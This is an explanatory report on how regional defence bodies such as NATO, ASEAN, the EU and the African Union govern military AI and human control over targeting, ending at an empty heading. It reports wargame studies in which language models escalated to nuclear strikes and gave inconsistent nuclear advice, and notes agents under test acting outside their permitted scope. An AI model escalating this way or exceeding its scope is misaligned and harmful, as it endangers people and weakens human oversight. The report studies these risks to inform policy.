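# Regional defence bodies and military AI: whether shared ethics, rules and research guidelines can keep humans in control

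## What regional defence bodies are and what they can decide

A regional defence body is a standing forum, alliance or agency through which the states of one region coordinate their defence policy. Some have a mutual-defence treaty and a military command, while others are little more than a yearly meeting of ministers. Since 2021 a number of them have adopted texts on military AI, which covers any AI used by armed forces, from software that orders spare parts to weapons that select their own targets. These texts raise the question of whether shared ethics, common rules and research guidelines can keep people in control of such systems.

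The effect of a text depends on who adopted it, by what procedure, and whether anyone follows up afterwards. Its tone is a poor guide, since a solemn declaration may oblige nobody to do anything and a dull clause in a grant regulation can stop a weapons project.

### Four kinds of body

NATO is a military alliance of 32 members in Europe and North America. Under a 1949 treaty, they promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and they maintain a far larger permanent command than any of the other three bodies. Every member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, which is at the top of a network of committees (NATO, *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*). The Council and its committees do not vote, and members instead consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all (NATO, 2023), so any single ally can block a text or weaken it. According to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI,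 2024), this consensus rule is not in the 1949 treaty, and the allies developed it through practice. Some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies disagreed over the war in Iraq, but without success.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) runs a different sort of body, a consensus forum called the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM). The ministers first met as a group in Kuala Lumpur on 9 May 2006, and ASEAN (2026) calls the meeting its "highest defence consultative and cooperative mechanism". The ADMM commands no forces, but it has produced practical measures: a direct communications link between defence establishments, guidelines for encounters at sea and in the air, and a network of experts on chemical, biological and radiological defence. A wider version, the ADMM-Plus, adds eight partners, including the United States, China, Russia and India, and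 has met annually since 2017 (ASEAN, 2026).

The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) requires members to decide by consultation and consensus and to stay out of each other's internal affairs. If consensus fails, the heads of government at the ASEAN Summit may choose another way to decide. The Charter's "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets willing members go ahead without the rest, but only on economic commitments. A group of willing defence ministries therefore has no ready-made way to adopt its own rule under the ASEAN name.

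The European Union is mostly not the strongest of the four bodies in defence, although it has its own law, budget and court. Article 42 of its founding treaty makes unanimity the rule for defence decisions and leaves NATO as the foundation of collective defence for those members that belong to it (European Union, 2012). The same article gives the European Defence Agency the job of identifying what equipment forces need, promoting ways to obtain it and helping the Council (the ministers of the member states) to evaluate progress, but these tasks carry no authority over national armies. Neighbouring articles rule out legislation in foreign and security policy, give the Court of Justice almost no jurisdiction over it, bar majority voting on anything with military implications, and keep the running costs of military operations out of the common budget (European Union, 2020). The Union still has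 its ordinary power over industry and research, which comes from outside the treaty's defence chapter. It used that power to create its strongest tool on military technology, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research and development.

The Peace and Security Council of the African Union is, on paper, the most intrusive of the four. Fifteen of the Union's 55 member states sit on the Council at a time, ten for two years and five for three. According to the African Union, they seek consensus but can decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority, and a state that is party to a conflict may not join the others' discussion of it. The Council can impose sanctions and recommend military intervention against war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In the African Union's *Protocol relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* (2002), all members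 agree to "accept and implement" its decisions. These powers are meant for crises, however. On arms control, the Council's mandate is only to encourage states to carry out the treaties they have joined, so it is not clear that a two-thirds vote could bind a ministry that wants to buy a targeting system.

### What they can adopt

These bodies can use six instruments, listed below roughly from weakest to strongest, though the same instrument can carry more force in one body than in another.

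The most common decision is a declaration, a statement that ministers adopt together. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted one in Vientiane on 20 November 2024 under the theme of peace, security and resilience (ASEAN, 2024). A declaration commits governments politically but not legally, and nobody checks compliance unless a later meeting returns to the subject. Governments nevertheless negotiate the wording. Before the October 2026 meetings in Cebu, a Philippine defence spokesperson said that the joint statements still awaited consensus (Daily Tribune, *ASEAN defense chiefs meet in Cebu for security talks*).

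A common position is an agreed line that members take towards the outside world, usually in UN negotiations. How strongly it binds them varies widely. ASEAN's members must only "endeavour to develop" common positions. African states adopted one on the illicit trade in small arms at Bamako in 2000. When the Council of the EU adopts a position, by contrast, member states have a legal duty to make their national policies conform to it. The Council and the EU's foreign policy chief monitor compliance, since the Court of Justice cannot. A member that abstains with a formal declaration need not apply the decision, but must not obstruct it.

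Principles are short lists of qualities that military systems should have, such as lawfulness or reliability. They are addressed to ministries, and each ministry normally judges its own conduct. Principles have almost no legal force, but they can still matter if engineers and lawyers turn them into test requirements, which is slow work and easy to skip.

Technical standards are much more concrete. NATO members have made hundreds of standardization agreements, on matters such as air-to-air refuelling and ammunition sizes. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) defines these as agreements to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". Under the alliance's manual for producing standards (NATO, 2022), allies enter these agreements voluntarily, but those that ratify must implement the standard in line with the reply they gave at ratification and report on how they do so.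 NATO committees monitor the reports and may "take actions to encourage" allies that fall behind. There are also standardization recommendations, which are not binding.

Allies have a practical reason to follow these standards even though there is no penalty for ignoring them. A tanker whose hose does not fit another ally's aircraft cannot refuel it, and the problem will show up in the first joint exercise. This incentive may not carry over to AI. A drone that gives its operator no real chance to intervene can still connect to the network, so a standard for human control, unlike one for fuel hoses, would need inspectors.

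The EU differs from the other regional bodies in attaching conditions to defence funding. Its *Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund* (2021), which runs until the end of 2027, sets the terms on which companies and institutes receive money. Article 36 (2024), a British organisation, describes the regulation as legally binding and notes that it excludes products that international law prohibits. The reasoning behind the original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, also tied eligibility to later developments in international law, so a future ban would make a product ineligible too. These conditions apply only to grant recipients, so a member state that develops the same product with its own money does not have to meet them.

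The European Commission, the Union's executive, carries out legal and ethical assessments before it grants funding. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls these assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" because they rest mainly on what applicants report about themselves. It also points out that the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 round under the EU's general financial rules. That is weaker evidence of lax checks, because there may have been no grounds to exclude anyone.

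The last instrument is the treaty, which binds every state that ratifies it. The ASEAN Charter, for example, could enter into force only after all ten original signatories had ratified it, and it obliges them to pass any domestic laws needed to implement it. The African Union's protocol on its Peace and Security Council entered into force about seventeen months after it was signed in July 2002. A treaty can create inspectors or a court, but it doesn't have to. A serious breach of the ASEAN Charter goes to the Summit, which decides by consensus by default and where the accused government has a seat. In practice, a grant condition that the funder can enforce may have more effect than a treaty whose own parties rule on breaches.

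### Military AI and where it comes from

Armed forces use much of their AI for tasks other than operating weapons. Air forces use software that reads sensor data from an engine and predicts which part will fail. Other software analyses intelligence. In 2017, for example, the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which trained image-recognition software to label vehicles and people in drone footage. Armed forces also use language models to summarise reports and draft plans.

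Decision-support systems are closer to the use of force. They recommend targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. The Israeli army has used one, which it calls the Gospel, to propose targets in Gaza for officers to approve. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some of these weapons date from the late twentieth century, such as the Israeli-made Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives onto the source.

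Systems can move easily between these groups. The same image-recognition model can mark objects on an analyst's map one year, help build a target list the next, and later guide a drone. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons leaves out most of the systems that shape decisions about force.

Civilian companies supply a good deal of this technology. Google worked on Project Maven but let the contract lapse because of staff protests. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all sell general-purpose AI models to businesses and the public. The civilian share of all military AI is hard to measure because armed forces rarely publish what their systems contain, and a defence contractor's product may include a commercial model. NATO lists the problems of using civilian-market products in military settings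 among the issues that need its attention.

A regional defence body deals with defence ministries, but the people who train an AI model, and can change it with an update, work for a company that may be on another continent. Most members of ASEAN and the African Union buy advanced AI rather than make it, so their influence comes from what they agree to buy and how they use it.

### The law that already applies

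These bodies all start from existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which governs an attack whether it is made with a rifle or an algorithm. The main modern statement of that law is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and four of its rules matter most here.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. An attack can be called off only if someone is able to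 notice the problem and still has time to stop it.

The fourth rule is the weapons review. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. AI makes the rule harder to apply because a software update can change how a system behaves after its review, and because a government may argue that a program that only recommends targets is not a weapon.

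The United States and Türkiye in NATO, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand in ASEAN, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The ASEAN Charter commits members to the humanitarian law that they have "subscribed to". The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind all these states as customary law. Whether the duty to review new weapons also binds them is disputed, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

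### Two aims

Humanitarian law gives regional texts a basis for keeping people in control of AI systems. An identified person should be able to understand, decide on and stop what a system does in time to affect the outcome.

Humanitarian law offers almost nothing for a second aim, which is to prevent whoever commands AI systems from settling political outcomes. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, and AI systems that do their work remove that check. The law regulates how a force fights but leaves open who inside a state may command it. ASEAN's Charter lists constitutional government among its principles, and the African Union's protocol recalls earlier decisions against unconstitutional changes of government, but both texts predate these systems.

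The first aim, keeping a human in control, can be met while the second fails. This would happen if a general staging a coup personally approved every action of an automated force, with full understanding and a working off switch.

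## What human control requires in practice

Approving the strike is only one of many decisions in an attack. Armed forces divide the process into stages: staff find a possible target, identify it, propose it for attack, check the proposal against the law, approve it, strike, and assess the damage. AI can do some of the work at every stage. The officer who approves a strike may control very little if software has determined which proposals the officer sees.

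### One attack, step by step

In an invented case, a surveillance drone films a lorry beside a warehouse on the edge of a town, and image-recognition software labels the lorry a probable rocket launcher. Months earlier, someone decided what the software would look for and how confident it must be before it raises an alert. That decision determines what everyone later in the process sees, though few people would call it an attack decision. The analyst on duty receives the alert without the reasons for the confidence threshold.

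A second program combines the footage with phone signals and past movements, and adds the lorry to a list of recommended targets. An analyst can understand this recommendation only if the screen shows the evidence for it, such as the footage, its age and the owner of the phone. If the screen shows only a score of 87, the analyst has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

The legal checks come next. Even if the lorry is a launcher, the rules on proportionality and precautions require someone to estimate who is inside the warehouse and to choose a time and a weapon that spare them. Refusing the strike is easiest at this point, because no weapon has been launched and the commander can ask for another hour of footage, although commanders buy fast targeting software largely to save that hour.

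After an attack is approved, how long anyone can still stop it depends on the weapon. An operator can steer some guided missiles away in their last seconds of flight, but nobody can call back an artillery shell. With an autonomous weapon, activation is the last point at which a person is certain to make a decision. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

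Finally, another drone films the wreckage. This damage assessment is a force's best chance to learn how often its software's recommendations are wrong. If staff record only whether the missile hit the vehicle, a strike on a bakery van mistaken for a military lorry counts as a success, and the software appears to make no mistakes.

Software has already made this chain much shorter. The Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other military data to help staff identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that twenty people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Some of the two thousand support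 staff could have noticed a mistake, although they were not there as a safeguard.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's place in this chain as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Guns that defend ships against missiles have a mode of this kind, because the crew has only seconds to react. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active.

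Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" identify a person's place in the decision process but give almost no information about what that person can do. An officer in the loop who has a few seconds and only a score to judge by may have less control than a supervisor on the loop who is watching one slow drone over an empty stretch of sea.

A human in the loop can also make the outcome worse. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. Human control protects people only if the person in the loop has the time, evidence and training to do better than the machine.

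### Three rival wordings

Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to write human control into a text. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts works there on a draft that diplomats call the rolling text. In November 2026 states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether it will be legally binding, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Three competing phrases are used in and around these talks.

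The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. Its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) argues that states must not permit any weapon that lacks such control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that people can be meaningfully responsible for an attack only if they had meaningful control over the weapon. This standard still permits many autonomous weapons, provided that their users can predict, limit and stop them. But it has no agreed legal definition, so a government can accept the standard and then declare that its own system meets it.

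The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is an easier standard to meet than human control. A commander exercises judgment by deciding to launch an autonomous weapon at a particular place and time, even if nobody can influence it afterwards. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and may sometimes be low. The standard therefore permits weapons that operate with a human out of the loop, as long as someone made a considered decision beforehand.

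The UN experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) contains a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair asked delegations whether this allows people to sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and attacks a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks. If it does, the compromise permits nearly everything that the American phrase permits; otherwise, it comes close to what the campaigners want. Until states answer, the armed force that uses the weapon will usually decide what the context calls for.

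The Harpy, a drone that dives onto radars, shows the difference. Suppose a commander launches one for two hours over a coastal area. The American standard is met if the commander had good reason to choose that area and period. Supporters of meaningful control would also ask whether the commander knew which radars were there, including any at a civilian airport, and whether anyone could call the drone off. The UN phrase allows either reading.

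The legal consequence of lacking control matters at least as much as the adjective used to describe that control, and the UN draft has become weaker on this point. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate control. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* objected that the draft set out duties concerning control but did not make clear that a lack of control warrants a ban. It also objected to the deletion of a passage that required the effects of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. Human Rights Watch was less concerned with which of the competing terms the draft used.

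The chair also moved the control requirement from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on new obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A year earlier, Article 36's *March GGE briefing note* (2025) had called the link between legal compliance and human control central to the whole text. The move affects which states are bound, because human control already binds every state if it follows from the existing law of armed conflict, but will bind only the states that accept the new instrument if it is a new obligation.

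All three phrases were written for weapons and mostly do not cover target-recommendation software. If an officer approves a name on a list and a pilot then drops the bomb, no autonomous weapon is involved. The July 2024 version of the UN draft did cover weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation", which Article 36 welcomed because it ruled out bad-faith readings. Nobody has defined how much checking makes an approval more than nominal.

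### A worked example

The arithmetic of review gives some idea. All the numbers in this example are invented. Software recommends 200 targets a day and 10% of the recommendations are wrong. The number of wrong targets that get through is:

wrong approvals = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If targeting software recommends 200 targets a day and 10% are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of the 20 errors will approve 8 wrong targets a day. If haste cuts the share they catch to 10%, they will approve 18, even though the software is the same and a human still approves every target.

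The difference comes from the time available for each case. Four reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 2,400 minutes between them, or 12 minutes for each of 200 cases.

| Time per case | Reviewer time for 200 cases | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong approvals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 40 hours | 60% | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 35% | 13 |
| 20 seconds | 1 hour 7 minutes | 10% | 18 |

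A faster flow of targets increases wrong approvals more than a smaller team does. Suppose the same four reviewers receive 600 recommendations instead of 200. They have 4 minutes for each, 60 of the recommendations are wrong, and they approve 39 of those. Wrong approvals rise almost fivefold when the list triples, because there are more errors and each one gets less attention.

Better software helps less if reviewers become less careful. If the error rate is halved to 5%, 10 of 200 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers have come to trust the system and catch only 10% of those errors, 9 get through, one more than with the worse software and careful review. Such a drop in vigilance is plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

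A force also has to measure the quantities in the formula. It knows how many recommendations it receives, but it can learn the error rate only through honest damage assessment, and the share of errors missed only by testing its reviewers. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray feed. A headquarters could similarly plant false targets in the review queue, provided it had a reliable way to remove them before anyone fired.

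### How often people accept a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a test of it in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the best informed.

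The nine countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. No country in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America took part, so regional bodies there would be relying on evidence about civilians, not soldiers, from other regions.

In the newest work, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each aircraft. The researchers analysed mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

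Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including the ones where the advice was right. The share of wrong advice that people accept is more useful for the formula above. A statistical model estimated that share at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, using only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and performance in practice.

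At face value, cadets resist bad advice about nine times in ten, far better than the invented reviewers manage even with 12 minutes per case. That rate may not hold in a headquarters, for several reasons. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer working through a list of recommendations sees the machine's answer first. They also had complete evidence in front of them. They were volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody was waiting for the next target. The comparison between cadets and the public is also imperfect, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later. The study is some evidence that training helps, although the cadets' results may also reflect the kind of person who goes to West Point.

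In the same experiment, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials. This measure is crude because it counts any failure to switch, even by people who were confident in their first answer. Still, commanders who see good recommendations rejected will press reviewers to be less strict. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but it means exaggerated claims about testing would weaken the review.

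The wider literature suggests that incentives affect automation bias. Among the studies collected in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for armed forces, because targeting officers are experts doing their own job. But a daily quota of approvals would give them much the same incentives as the online workers.

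### The dispute over Gaza

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns the Israeli army. In April 2024 the sister publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army used a system called Lavender, which is separate from the Gospel, to identify people as targets. Fortune (2024) noted that the account rested on several sources within Israeli intelligence.

The +972 article *'Lavender'* reports that early in the war the Israeli army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to the article, the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* recounts that an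 intelligence office had earlier told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The Israeli military disputes this picture. In a reply that The Conversation also quotes, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It describes the system's output as advisory and says that people make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also rejects "outright" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

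Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early claim that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the individual reviewers were not hasty, but the people who set the threshold are responsible for the errors.

Both accounts could be true. The military's reply describes a rule, and the sources describe how some officers worked, who may have ignored it. Settling the question would require the army's own records of how long each approval took, what the analyst opened before deciding, and how many recommendations analysts refused. The public hasn't seen such records, and few existing texts on military AI would oblige a state to keep them.

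### Advice from language models in a crisis

AI recommendations include target lists and a language model's advice in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't cover the analysis and list of options that reach the decision-maker, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

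*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival states. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises over 329 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

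Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the story. The setup also encouraged conflict, since every game produced a winner, and in most matches random accidents made a player's action more escalatory than the one it had chosen. The study had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. The study shows that a model that looks cautious in one test can be reckless in another. It is weaker evidence about what advice a model would give a staff officer.

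The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, comes closer to that situation. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, and eight models answered every version of them five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of any model's answers. The benchmark included no human answers, so it can't show whether a panel of generals would have threatened more or less often.

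The inconsistency of the answers matters more for human control. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one answer with a confident rationale and cannot tell that asking again might have produced the opposite. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

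The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each condition. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, launches fell from 93% with an instruction to reason in English to 37% with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. The models were told to win a game in which launching was the best move by design, so the high rates partly reflect obedience to instructions. This does not so easily explain the differences between languages, which imply that a defence ministry working in Thai or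 Swahili cannot rely on safety tests in English.

Nobody yet knows why models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, concludes that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning or crisis response unless outsiders can audit its safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for that use. One danger he lists is "decision laundering", a term that fits a staff presenting its own preference as the outcome of a simulation so that nobody has to answer for it.

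### Five questions for any text

The same five questions apply to a ministers' declaration, a set of principles or a funding regulation.

1. Which systems does the text cover? It may name only autonomous weapons, or also the software that compiles target lists and the language model that drafts a commander's options. Control also has to reach beyond the targeting chain, because in 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents under test, none of them weapons, had acted outside their permitted scope.

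2. Which decisions does it cover? The approval of a strike is the obvious one. Others are the confidence threshold, the number of recommendations per day, the civilian harm that commanders will accept, and the installation of a software update.

3. What must the person be able to do? "Human control" is too vague to test. A usable text would require that reviewers can see the evidence behind a recommendation, have a minimum time for each case, can refuse without penalty and can stop the system before it acts. Engineers have to build most of these abilities in before a force buys the system, which is why the EU's engineering requirements matter.

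4. Who checks? It may be the unit itself, its ministry, the other members of the regional body or an outside inspector. Any of them would need logs of approvals and refusals, damage assessments and the results of tests with planted errors.

5. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing at all, a request for an explanation, the loss of funding, the withdrawal of the system from service or a prosecution.

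## ASEAN: a consensus statement by defence ministers

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. Zaqy Mohamad (2025), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, told a conference in Seoul on Singapore's behalf that it was the first text on military AI from the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM). The statement is three pages long and has no legal force. The ministers presented it as a statement on cooperation, which takes up most of the text.

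### What the ministers promised

ASEAN's (2025) statement has thirteen opening paragraphs followed by four commitments. In such texts, governments use the opening paragraphs to record what they believe or have noticed, and promise action only in the commitments. The ministers note that their defence establishments are already bringing AI into military use. They credit it with greater precision, and list an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among its risks.

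The statement mentions human control only in its opening part. The ministers recognise a need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force", but they do not promise to introduce any. The words "relate to" are also very loose, and could cover anything from a lecture on the law of targeting to a stop button. The UN draft on autonomous weapons also pairs "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, so governments that favour either one could sign the statement.

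The ministers commit to promoting the accountable and responsible use of AI. They will also promote joint work to narrow the technological gap between members, for example through training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". They will develop shared knowledge through ASEAN's existing cyber defence bodies, and encourage the expert groups of the wider forum, the ADMM-Plus, to take up AI "where appropriate". A ministry could meet most of these commitments with small steps, such as sending officers to a workshop.

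The statement's firmest wording is in its commitment on responsible use, where the ministers undertake to ensure that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons had agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which requires people to keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The ASEAN ministers' commitment repeats the point about machines but omits the requirement about weapons decisions.

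That omission matters because an officer can be responsible for a decision without controlling it. For example, an officer might have 20 seconds to approve each name on a target list. ASEAN's wording makes the officer responsible for a wrongful strike and rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't guarantee the officer more time or access to the evidence. An army could comply fully by punishing people for mistakes they had no way of noticing. A more hopeful argument is that commanders who know they will be blamed will demand systems they can check. That probably works where somebody investigates and prosecutes bad strikes, but it does very little where nobody does.

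### The statement under five questions

The statement covers nearly all military AI systems, which is its best feature. The ministers wrote about AI "in the defence sector", not just in weapons, so the commitment on responsible use applies to software that compiles a target list and to a language model that drafts a commander's options. The passage on human control is narrower because it concerns only "the use of force". A ministry could argue that a program that only recommends targets does not use force and so falls outside that passage.

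The ministers did not name any decisions that their statement covers. They did not mention the confidence threshold at which software raises an alert, the number of targets a headquarters approves in a day, or the installation of an update.

*What must a person be able to do?* The statement also does not require that anyone be able to see the evidence behind a recommendation, refuse the recommendation or stop the system.

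Nobody is responsible for checking whether members follow the statement. Members do not have to report on what they have done, and the ministers set no date for a review. The bodies they mention, such as the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence in Singapore, share information and train people but do not inspect armies.

It is hard to see how a member could breach the statement. If an ASEAN army bought a drone that nobody could call back after launch, its government could say that it was still promoting responsible use, as it had promised.

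So the statement does not bind anyone to keep a person in control, but it still has some use as a reference. A defence ministry lawyer who wants a contract to require a stop function can now cite a text that the minister approved, and a diplomat can ask why a later draft is weaker than the one all members accepted in Penang.

### How consensus and non-interference shape the wording

ASEAN decides by consensus, so every government must accept every clause. The hedges in the statement probably mark points where some governments would not have accepted firmer wording. Safeguards must be consistent with members' "respective obligations" under international law, and those obligations differ because five members have not joined Additional Protocol I. Technology transfer is on "mutually agreed terms", so a richer member need not share any technology it would rather keep.

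ASEAN's principle of non-interference mainly affects verification. A duty to report how often officers refuse the software's recommendations would let one government ask another how its army chooses targets. That question is among the most sensitive for members with disputed borders or an internal war. The statement leaves out verification, and the ministers would probably not have agreed to it otherwise.

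Muhammad Faizal (2025), a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, offers a reading in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* under which this is not a failure. ASEAN is not a military alliance, and it works through meetings, dialogues and consultations. Its members want unity from the process, and a group that proves useful on new technology gives them a reason to stay united. On that view, the statement had achieved much of its purpose once everyone had signed it. But unity among ministers has no direct effect on the officer with the target list, and it can help only if a more specific text comes later.

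Consensus can produce specific and even binding texts. Southeast Asian governments signed a treaty in 1995 that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the ADMM has agreed on guidelines that tell military pilots what to do when they encounter each other's aircraft. Whether members agree to such texts seems to depend on whether they see a danger to themselves in having no rule. Two fighter pilots who misread each other can start a war between neighbours, whereas careless use of targeting software mostly harms people inside one country or on the other side of a war.

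### The civilian guide

In the statement, the ministers welcomed one text that is more detailed, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which ASEAN's digital ministers had issued in 2024. It is a voluntary guide for companies and other organisations that build or use AI. It has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Its stated scope is commercial and non-military or dual-use applications.

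Under the guide, an organisation decides how much human involvement a system needs by estimating how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. If both are high, a person should make the decision. If both are low, as with a shop's product recommendations, the system can run without human involvement. In cases in between, a person watches the system and can take over.

Applied to targeting software, this method would put a person in the loop almost by default, which is firmer than anything the defence ministers agreed. It would first need rewriting, because a company tries to avoid harm while an army that fires a missile intends it. The rewritten method would have to count only the harm that the law of armed conflict forbids. The method also does not specify how long the person needs or what the screen should show, and neither do the loop labels it borrows.

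### What the defence institutes proposed in Pattaya

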